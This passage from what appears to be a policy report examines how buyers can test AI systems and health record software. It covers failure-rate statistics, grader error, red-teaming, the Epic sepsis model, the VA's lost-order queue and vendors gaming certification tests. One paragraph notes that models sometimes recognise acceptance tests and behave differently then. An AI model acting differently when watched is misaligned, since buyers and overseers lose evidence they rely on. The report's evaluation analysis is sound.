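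Some obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work. The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification for the whole system, written by the project manager, with one agent that had the authority to fix any safety problem in the system. These remedies are all configuration choices. If the city replaces its single assistant with one agent that finds the rules, another that works out the payment, and a third that writes the reply, it has a new system to test, even if the underlying model is the same. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, on tasks that forced a trade-off, so their figures do not predict results in benefits work. They are still strong evidence that a test of the model alone can miss a large fault in the system.

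### How rare a failure a test can rule out

For rare failures, even a perfect copy of the configured system leaves the buyer with a problem of numbers. Suppose each trial is an independent draw from the questions people will really ask, and the system fails with probability *p* on each. The chance of *n* trials without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

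(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of *n* trials finds no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the test would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the owner of a national service that receives 200,000 prompts a day can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That would allow up to about 200 failures a day, which the test can't distinguish from zero. The table gives the number of trials needed for stricter and looser limits, and for a test that allows one failure.

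| Limit on the failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials if one failure is allowed | Failures a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 2 |

Running the prompts is easy because software can send them automatically, but marking the answers takes staff time. At two minutes an answer, staff would need 100 hours to mark 3,000 trials and 10,000 hours to mark 300,000, which is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

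During the GOV.UK Chat pilots, the safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the assistant. Even if those attempts had been independent and typical of future ones, the rule's upper bound on the success rate would still be 3/508, or about 1 in 170 attempts.

A clean test record is weak evidence that the service will run for long without a failure. Suppose the service's owner initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over one half. So after 3,000 clean trials, the owner has roughly even odds of getting through another 3,000 prompts without a failure. At 200,000 prompts a day, the service handles that many in about 22 minutes.

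Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because they would require far too much testing. Showing that software fails no more than once in a billion hours, for example, would take about three billion hours of running without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

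Evidence from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method for self-driving vehicles that combines test results with the assessor's prior confidence in the vehicle. If that confidence was fairly high, the remaining testing can become feasible.

How much a buyer learns from clean trials depends heavily on the starting assumptions. As a simplified example, suppose a buyer is 90 percent sure that a product never fails in a certain way, and expects that if it can fail, it will do so once in 1,000 uses. About 750 clean trials would raise the buyer's confidence to 95 percent. If the expected failure rate were instead once in 50,000 uses, the same increase would take about 37,000 clean trials. The buyer also needs a good reason for the original 90 percent, such as records of the same system in similar use. The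 vendor's reputation is a poor substitute for such records, and confidence gained from testing one version does not automatically carry over to the next.

### False acceptance and imperfect graders

Buyers with small budgets may be tempted to accept a product after a few hundred clean trials. Suppose the city's limit for serious errors is 1 in 1,000, but the assistant's true rate is 0.2 percent, or twice that. The city asks 500 questions and will accept the assistant if it makes no serious error. The chance of a clean result is:

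(1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The city therefore has a 37 percent chance of accepting a product whose true failure rate is above the city's limit. It would need about 1,500 questions to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

If the grader catches only 80 percent of serious errors, the average measured rate will be 0.16 percent instead of 0.2 percent, and the chance of an apparently clean result rises to 45 percent. The upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*, so the city would need 3,750 apparently clean trials to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Since the city can't be sure that the grader catches 80 percent, a cautious estimate would use the 71 percent at the bottom of the earlier range, which raises the required number of trials to about 4,200.

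These calculations assume that the grader's mistakes are spread evenly. Suppose it misses every error about self-employed residents because it misapplies the rules in the same way as the assistant. It might still catch 80 percent of errors overall, but no number of extra trials would reveal these errors. Someone who knows the rules for self-employed residents has to mark some of the answers about them.

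False alarms are easier to handle than missed errors. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers would report about five serious errors in 500 trials of a perfect assistant, and the city would almost always reject the assistant. Staff can mostly solve this problem by checking the few answers the grader flags. To find the errors it missed, they would have to search through the hundreds of answers it passed.

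A strict test can also reject good products. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the rate the city allows. It has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the city allows one failure and increases the test to 4,700 trials, the chance of passing rises to 32 percent. A buyer that wants to avoid both accepting bad products and rejecting good ones needs a much larger test, or a product far better than its limit.

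### Repeated questions and hostile users

All of these figures depend on independent trials, and a language model test rarely consists of them. The city might reach 3,000 trials by asking 300 questions ten times each. The repeats are useful because the assistant's answers vary, but ten answers to one question are usually more alike than answers to ten different questions. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials as:

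*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (complete agreement). With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide as much information as about 545 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 180. With complete agreement, the trials are equivalent to only 300 independent ones. Rewording the same questions has a similar effect if the assistant treats the versions alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a more formal approach to making cautious claims when test results may be correlated.

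Failures can also cluster in daily use. If the city changes its rent rules and nobody updates the assistant's documents, every answer about the change may be wrong on the same morning. An average of one failure per 1,000 prompts could mean a few errors every day or a large number on a single day.

Layers of safeguards raise the same difficulty. Suppose the assistant makes a serious error once in 1,000 answers, and a second program that checks its replies misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, a serious error reaches a resident once in 100,000 answers. But both programs might misread the same ambiguous rule, and if the checker misses half of the assistant's serious errors, one reaches a resident in every 2,000 answers. Butler and Finelli identified the same problem in fault-tolerant software, where engineers rely on separately written versions of a program to fail independently.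 The city should therefore test the layers together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

The assumptions don't hold at all for hostile users, who look for failures, learn from each refusal, and can repeat or share whatever works. An ordinary resident just wants an answer and comes across a failure only by chance. If one attack prompt in 100,000 succeeds and an attacker uses software to send 100,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. Once the attacker has a reliable method, the original rate no longer predicts how often attacks will succeed.

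A buyer can hire people to attack the system before launch, which is known as red-teaming. Any successful attack reveals a weakness. If none succeeds, the result depends on the attackers' skill, time and access, and no version of the 3/*n* rule can convert it into a failure rate for future attacks. The city can still use the findings to limit what the assistant may do, for example by blocking its access to residents' files so that it can't be tricked into disclosing them.

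### What a paid interface leaves unseen

Most buyers use a frontier model through a paid interface. Their software sends text and a few settings to the vendor's computers and receives text back. Lanus and colleagues describe an alternative in which buyers run the model on their own machines, but this is possible only if the developer makes the model available to run that way.

The buyer can see the final answers to its own questions through the interface. It usually can't inspect the model's internal calculations or its training data, so it can't check whether the model had already seen similar test questions. It also can't always tell what produced an answer. A refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, which the vendor could later relax without changing the model. The vendor may also send some requests to a cheaper model. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before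 they answer, but the buyer may receive only a summary of it, or none of it.

How much a buyer needs inside access to the model depends on the fault. To find out whether the assistant gives worse answers to people who write in poor English, the city can send matched pairs of questions and compare the replies. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggested that this depends more on sending many queries than on having inside access. An objective hidden in the model is harder to detect this way, as is a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. A buyer that doesn't know those conditions will probably never test them, so its clean results are almost no evidence that the fault is absent.

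Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so good behaviour during an acceptance test does not always predict later behaviour. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine more than a model's answers.

Testing through the interface also lets the vendor see the city's questions, because they pass through the vendor's computers. The contract determines whether the vendor may keep the questions or use them for training. The city could forbid both, but it would have difficulty checking compliance. It is safer to hold back part of the question set and to write new questions before any test that a later decision depends on.

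## What hospitals' tests of health record systems found and missed

US hospitals have spent more than fifteen years buying and configuring electronic health record (EHR) systems, the software in which hospitals and clinics keep patient records and order drugs and tests. Patients' safety depends on this software, so hospitals' experience gives some idea of what buyers' tests catch. Hospitals bought these systems quickly. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the federal government paid out more than $30 billion under the HITECH Act of 2009 to encourage their adoption, and that more than 95 percent of hospitals now have one. The systems are complex, and hospitals adapt them heavily, for example by choosing which safety warnings doctors see. Certifiers checked each vendor's product but not each hospital's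 set-up, which left each hospital to test its own.

### The Leapfrog drug-order test

When a doctor orders a drug, the record system can compare the order with the patient's allergies, age, diagnoses and other drugs, then show a warning or block the order. Researchers at the University of Utah and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston designed a test of this function. The Leapfrog Group, which publishes safety ratings of US hospitals, includes it in a free and voluntary annual survey. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe the procedure:

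1. The hospital downloads profiles of invented patients, with their diagnoses and laboratory results, and staff admit them in the hospital's own live system as if they were real.
2. A clinician who knows the system enters drug orders for these patients. Experts based almost all of the dangerous orders on real cases in which a drug had injured or killed someone.
3. The clinician records whether the system warns about each order, blocks it or lets it through.
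4. The hospital submits the responses and immediately gets a score, which is the percentage of dangerous orders that triggered a warning or a block.

A system that warned about every order would score 100 percent and be useless, so the test includes harmless control orders. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these or take longer than six hours, though most finish in two or three. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders and is told which dangerous ones its system missed only if the mistake would probably have been fatal, so it can't simply add warnings for the drugs on the test.

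The test can be this short because the warnings follow fixed rules. If a hospital has switched off the warning for a certain type of order, every such order goes through without one, so a single test order reveals the fault. The rule of three, which shows how many tests it takes to rule out rare random failures, matters much less for this kind of fault.

Classen and colleagues analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. Basic checks cover problems such as allergies and harmful drug interactions. Advanced checks need more information about the patient, such as diagnoses or kidney function.

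| Dangerous orders caught, on average | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergies only | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Conflicts with a diagnosis only | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After a decade of use, the average hospital's system still let through about a third of the dangerous orders. The national figure was probably worse, because hospitals that volunteer for a safety test are likely to care more about safety, and the researchers kept the better result when a hospital took the test twice in a year. The trend is harder to interpret because the 2009 and 2018 averages mostly describe different hospitals. Only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009, compared with 1,812 in 2018.

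The scores also seem to matter for patients. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five points higher they scored on the test. This correlation may arise only because better-run hospitals do well on both measures.

### The same product in different hospitals

The choice of vendor explained only 9.9 percent of the variation in scores between hospitals, although average scores ranged from 53.4 to 67.4 percent by vendor. In most hospitals the software failed to catch every order on the test, but it was capable of doing so, since each of the nine leading systems had a perfect score in at least one hospital.

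Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span before any hospital had configured it. Medi-Span, made by Wolters Kluwer, is a database of drug rules that hospitals connect to their record systems to generate warnings. With every warning switched on, it scored 94 percent on a 2018 version of the Leapfrog test. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged 61.1 percent in 2017, 65.7 percent in 2018 and 68.8 percent in 2019. Individual hospitals' scores in 2018 ranged from 24 to 100 percent. Medi-Span by itself caught every order likely to kill the patient, while the hospitals caught 81 percent of them on average.

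Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in showing that the fault lies with its customers. The comparison also makes the product look better than it would in use, because no hospital would run it with every possible warning on. Doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them all. Some of the 28-point gap in 2018 therefore reflects sensible choices by hospitals, though losing warnings about fatal orders is harder to defend.

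Local configuration can close gaps in a vendor's product as well as open them. For drugs given by the wrong route, the hospitals averaged 95 percent and Medi-Span only 50, partly because its makers had left out situations they considered unlikely. Many hospitals remove the dangerous option from the order menu instead of relying on warnings, so a doctor can order vincristine, a cancer drug, into a vein but not into the spine.

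Other failures come from a hospital's records. Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but the warning depends on the pregnancy status in the patient's record, which most hospitals struggle to keep up to date. Testing the product alone would not find this fault.

Scores vary even among hospitals under the same management. In one group of 17 hospitals with the same record system and drug database, scores on the 2024 test ranged from 69 to 93 percent. In another group of 16, they ranged from 26 to 89 percent. These preliminary results suggest that one buyer's test may not show how well the same product will work for another.

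An acceptance test based on doctors' satisfaction would have done little to identify the systems that let dangerous orders through. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared Leapfrog scores at 112 hospitals with 5,689 doctors' ratings of the software. A one-point difference in a doctor's rating, on a five-point scale, was associated with a difference of only 1.1 percentage points in the hospital's score.

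### What hospitals did with their scores

A test makes patients safer only if the hospital acts on the result. Holmgren and Bates studied 1,183 hospitals that took the Leapfrog test in both 2017 and 2018 in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (2021). Leapfrog publishes a label for each hospital's result. In 2017, hospitals that scored at least 50 percent got "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", and those that scored between 30 and 50 percent got "Substantial Demonstration".

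A hospital at 49 percent is much like one at 51 percent except for its label, so a later difference between them is probably due to the label. Holmgren and Bates estimated that hospitals just below the cutoff improved by 8.4 percentage points more in the following year than those just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 16.8 points, and a simpler model gave an estimate of 4.7 points. But 57 of the 60 versions of their analysis gave a statistically significant result. They found no sign that hospitals had improved their scores by adding needless warnings.

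The gains came mainly from basic checks, which a hospital may be able to switch on within a year. For advanced checks, where hospitals were weakest, the data couldn't show whether the label had any effect.

The pass mark was also very low. A hospital could earn the top label while its system let through half of the dangerous orders, and that label gave it less reason to improve. If the mildly worded lower label, "Substantial Demonstration", was enough to prompt repairs, a higher pass mark might have prompted more hospitals to make them, though the study did not test this.

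### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of health record systems, also sells prediction tools that run inside them. One tool scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had published a thorough outside test.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

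At the alert setting studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, while raising alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. Only about 12 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The alerts would also have given doctors little new information, because the model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 7 percent of sepsis cases.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic developed the model from cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way partly predicts what doctors are already doing. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the doctors had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong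 but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A buyer that accepted Epic's figure without asking what it measured would not have learned how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors acted.

Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) reported Epic's reply that the researchers had left out the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. Epic therefore expected its customers to run an acceptance test, but many did not. The test would have needed little data. About one Michigan stay in 15 involved sepsis, so 1,500 stays, or roughly two weeks' worth, would have contained about 100 cases. With a true miss rate of 67 percent, a sample of that size would usually give an estimate between 58 and 76 percent, which is imprecise but enough to show that the model missed most cases.

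The model's accuracy depended heavily on the hospital in later tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, which are arguably the hospitals that had the most use for it.

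Conditions at one hospital can change too. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43 percent within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra alerts were accurate, but staff had to deal with more alerts than a test in 2019 would have predicted.

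In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital retrain it on its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own range for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to the outside researchers' results.

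The buyer still has a lot to check. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even at the right settings, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged had sepsis. The AUCs also exclude patients who already met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable at that point. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases.

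Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, came closest to a true acceptance test. The group trained the new version of the sepsis model on its own records, then ran it silently for almost six months before considering it for clinical use (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The model scored every adult patient, but no clinician saw the scores, so a bad prediction could not affect care. The researchers then compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 visits, using three definitions of sepsis.

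The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. At one balanced setting, under the definition Epic used to train it, the model caught 82 percent of cases and typically gave 3.4 hours' warning. Staff would have had to examine almost nine patients to find each real case. A silent run can't show whether the warnings save lives, because nobody acts on them, but it gives a hospital the numbers to decide whether the extra work is worthwhile.

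By 2026, Epic and its critics largely agreed that local tests were needed. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. The reviewers put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65 and called for local validation. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its older models, and that it also advises customers to validate locally. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after the newer version came out.

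### The Veterans Affairs record system

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals for military veterans, had far more money and staff than a typical hospital. It chose a record system from Cerner, which Oracle later bought, and first switched it on at the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020.

Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022) explains that the software sent orders with incomplete routing information to a holding area called the "unknown queue". The clinicians at Spokane didn't know about this feature. The VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) that thousands of orders for medical care had gone there. The software didn't notify the doctors who placed them that the orders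 hadn't reached their destination.

The VA's health service began a clinical review in June 2021. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 cases of harm. They classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans* describes one case in which nobody scheduled follow-up care for a patient. He later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and had to be admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

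The Inspector General found no evidence that the vendor had given the VA usable information about the queue before the launch. Whatever testing the VA did beforehand did not reveal that orders could disappear this way. A test that ends when the software accepts an order can easily miss this fault, because nothing looks wrong to the person who placed the order. To catch it, someone has to check at the laboratory or appointments desk that the order arrived. The test also needs to include the incomplete orders that real clinics produce, because complete orders did not go to the queue.

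The Leapfrog test would not have found the fault either. It measures whether a system stops dangerous orders, so a hospital could get a perfect score even if its system failed to deliver good ones. Each test covers the failures its designers had in mind. The vendor was best placed to know about this one.

The vendor and the VA made changes to keep orders out of the queue, but it still held more than 200 orders in May 2022, according to VA OIG (2022). Staff at every new site would have to keep checking it.

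Spokane had in effect become a pilot, and it revealed other faults too. For example, changes to a patient's list of current medicines did not reliably show up at the next appointment. VA OIG (2024) told Congress that VA leaders knew in 2021 that staff were having difficulties but chose to install the system at four more medical centres. Safety and usability problems that the VA had already identified remained after the launch in Columbus, Ohio, in April 2022.

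The VA then largely paused the project for years to fix errors, according to *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky* (Olsen, 2026). GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026) reports that the project resumed in 2026, had added 13 sites by November, and was planned to speed up. The VA intends to double the rollout in 2027, but auditors still could not verify its estimate of $56.5 billion for the whole project, according to *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026). The number of new sites doesn't show whether they have avoided the problems of the old ones.

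### Tests that came after the purchase

On the first of the three views about who should test, buyers' own tests should have caught dangerous faults in record systems. They caught many, but mostly in systems that hospitals were already using on patients. Leapfrog designed its test for live systems, so a hospital usually takes it after the purchase, often years later. But a hospital could enter the same invented patients and orders in its configured system during the weeks before launch, and refuse to switch over until the worst faults were fixed. Mass General Brigham's silent run shows that even a prediction model can be tested at length on real patients before any doctor relies on it.

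Few hospitals tested early, with only 157 taking the Leapfrog test in 2009, the year of the HITECH Act. Almost 3,000 took it in 2024, but nearly every hospital had bought its system years earlier. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without any validation of their own. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model, and there are few published tests of it by comparison, though some hospitals may have tested it without publishing the results.

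The cases also give some support to the other two views. The Leapfrog test is partly a shared test, because experts write the orders once and each hospital runs them on its own set-up. A small hospital can therefore run a well-designed test with a few hours' work. Cities that buy the same benefits assistant could do something similar. A central body would write the questions about federal programmes, and each city would put them to the assistant as it had configured it, so the shared questions would also test the local set-up.

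An earlier check at the vendor might have done more good than any number of local tests for the faults in the sepsis model and the VA's system. Epic chose the definition of sepsis, and the vendor of the VA's system designed the unknown queue. An independent examiner with access to the design could have questioned either decision once, on behalf of all customers. Hospitals that tested locally could find the resulting errors, but each had to do so separately.

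### How record systems differ from general-purpose models

A drug warning is much easier to test than an answer from a language model. Experts can agree in advance that a given order is dangerous, and the system either warns about it or doesn't. Repeating the order normally produces the same response. The city's assistant can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, and two staff members may disagree about whether an answer is misleading or just incomplete. A test that takes a hospital an afternoon might therefore take the city weeks.

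Epic's sepsis model is somewhere in between. It is a statistical model and makes many errors, but it predicts only one thing. The hospital's records later show whether the patient developed sepsis, so Mass General Brigham could check almost 200,000 visits by computer. If the assistant wrongly tells a resident that she doesn't qualify for help with rent, she may not apply, and the city's records may never show the error.

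Repairs are also easier in a record system. A hospital that scores badly on drug interactions can often switch on the missing warnings itself. A city that finds a fault in a language model can change the model's instructions, documents or filters, but it usually can't correct the model itself. Because a new instruction may alter answers to other questions, the city would have to rerun much of the test after each repair.

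Co and colleagues expect hospitals to face similar difficulties when AI is added to their record systems. They think AI-based drug warnings may vary even more between hospitals than current warnings do, because the results will depend on each hospital's data as well as its settings, and may change as the data change. They recommend testing these tools at least once a year with a method like Leapfrog's.

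Record systems are also a poor guide to the most serious risks of general-purpose AI models. Drug warnings don't have to withstand hostile users, and a hospital's record system doesn't help anyone outside the hospital build a weapon. Hospitals tested whether the software suited its use and whether it harmed their patients. Their results are no evidence that a buyer could tell whether a frontier model is safe to sell.

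## Whether a certificate can replace the buyer's own test

To get federal money for a record system, hospitals had to use a certified one, so an outside examiner had tested the product before they signed a contract. That may partly explain why so few hospitals ran their own tests before launch. If a certificate can replace a buyer's test, those hospitals lost little by skipping theirs, and a city buying a benefits assistant could also rely on a certificate.

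The case for certification, like the case for shared testing, is that one expert test can serve every buyer. If a thorough test of a chatbot costs $200,000, fifty cities testing separately would spend $10 million, while a single certifier could test it for $4,000 per city. If the certifier refuses to approve the chatbot, the vendor can also lose a whole market instead of one sale.

A certificate can replace the buyer's test only under four conditions. The standard has to cover the danger that worries the buyer. The test has to be unpredictable enough that the vendor cannot prepare the product just to pass it. The certifier has to be able to fail a vendor without losing business. Somebody has to keep checking after certification, because products change and some faults appear only in use. The US certification programme for health record systems has run for more than 15 years, long enough to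 show what happens when these conditions are not met.

### The programme for health record systems

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the programme. It is voluntary, but vendors had little choice about joining. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, providers who adopted certified software early could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare or $63,750 through Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes. From 2015, Medicare reduced its payments to providers who did not use certified software. To get a certificate, a vendor states that its product meets ONC's criteria and must then pass tests by an accredited certifier. The vendor chooses and pays the certifier.

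The certification criteria mostly describe functions, such as sending a prescription or exporting a patient's record. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites an evaluation that concluded the certification process is not designed to prevent patient harm. The required usability tests did not include a representative sample of users or real clinical scenarios, or simulate the changes each hospital makes when it configures the software. A system could therefore meet the criteria and still let through a third of the dangerous drug orders on the Leapfrog test, as the average hospital's system did in 2018.

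### eClinicalWorks

The programme's best-known failure involved eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US vendors of record systems. One criterion required the software to use standardised drug codes, which allow different systems to identify the same drug. The software was supposed to retrieve any code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the government alleged that the company had instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the program. The product passed without the certifier finding out.

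Such a shortcut works only if the vendor knows the test in advance, so the certifier needed an unpredictable test more than a longer one. If the full database had held 10,000 codes, testing a single drug chosen at random would have had a 99.8 percent chance of exposing the shortcut.

The government also alleged that the software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log and, in certain situations, did not reliably record orders for scans or check for drug interactions. It said the software also failed to meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another vendor's system, which would have made it harder for a dissatisfied customer to leave.

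The case began when Brendan Delaney sued on 1 May 2015 under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. Delaney was a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency and had helped many providers install the product. He alleged that, among other problems, the software failed to document and display information on patients' medicines and laboratory results. The government joined the case in May 2017 and filed its own, broader complaint. It argued that doctors had claimed federal payments for using software that did not qualify, and that the vendor had caused those false claims.

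The company and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, a developer $50,000, and two project managers $15,000 each, for a total of about $155 million. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its product. Delaney received about $30 million. *Electronic Health Records Vendor To Pay The Largest Settlement*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, notes that the claims were only allegations and that liability was not determined.

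Ropes & Gray thought the government's allegations arguably read more like "hyper-technical critiques" of a very complex program than a description of fraud. That is reasonable for some of the defects, since any large program has faults that a hostile reader could list. It is less convincing for the drug codes because, if the allegation was true, somebody built a feature only to pass the test.

The settlement also made up for some of what the certificate had failed to provide. For five years, the company had to pay an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and report every six months. It had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, publish a full list of them on its customer portal, and offer updated versions for free. Customers could also have their data transferred to another vendor without penalty. A buyer might want such checks and remedies from the start,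 but customers got them only after a whistleblower had sued.

Later settlements suggest that eClinicalWorks was not an isolated case. In 2019, Greenway Health agreed to pay $57.25 million. The Justice Department alleged that Greenway had modified the software it used in its test run so that the certifier would believe the product could handle the required clinical vocabulary. In 2023, NextGen Healthcare settled for $31 million over an allegation that it had passed using an additional program designed only to run the certification test scripts. Both cases also included allegations that the company illegally paid customers to recommend its product, and neither settlement determined liability.

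Practice Fusion's $145 million settlement in 2020 partly concerned its certification. More seriously, the company admitted taking payments from an opioid manufacturer to influence what doctors prescribed through alerts in its software. The certifier's tests did not address this, and the alerts could work exactly as designed and still endanger patients. A handful of settlements don't establish how common cheating was among hundreds of certified products, but they show that vendors could get past the certifiers in several ways, and for years.

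### Certified products with incomplete usability tests

Vendors did not always need to deceive anyone to be certified without meeting the requirements. ONC required them to describe how they had designed their products around users' needs and to report on usability tests. Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, and his colleagues looked for these reports from the 50 vendors with the most customers in the federal payment programme. Vendors had to publish the reports, but only 41 were publicly available (Medical Xpress, 2015). Of those 41 vendors, 34 percent, or about 14, had not stated their design process as required.

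The tests themselves were often inadequate. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* reports that 63 percent of the vendors whose results the team analysed had tested with fewer than the recommended 15 users, and 17 percent had used no physicians to test systems intended for physicians. Another 12 percent of the reports were too vague to show whether any physicians had taken part. All of these products were certified, even though the certifiers could have found the gaps by reading the reports.

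In *Written Testimony* to a federal advisory group, Ratwani and Hettinger (2016) asked for closer oversight of the certifiers and for reviewers with the right expertise. They also pointed out that buyers could not compare results because each vendor wrote its own test scenarios, and they wanted standard scenarios that every vendor would have to use. Standard scenarios alone would bring back the problem with the 16 drug codes, because a vendor can prepare for any scenario it has already seen. A certifier could avoid this by drawing scenarios at random from a large pool of comparable ones, much as Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders.

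Even good scenarios would not have shown how a product worked after a hospital customised it. Outside experts who wanted to find out struggled to access the software, and some vendors prohibited the publication of screenshots or of hazards that users had found.

ONC could investigate products after certification, either in response to a complaint or at random. In September 2017, less than four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement, it relaxed the programme instead. It let vendors declare their own compliance with 30 of the 55 criteria and stopped enforcing a requirement that certifiers carry out random checks.

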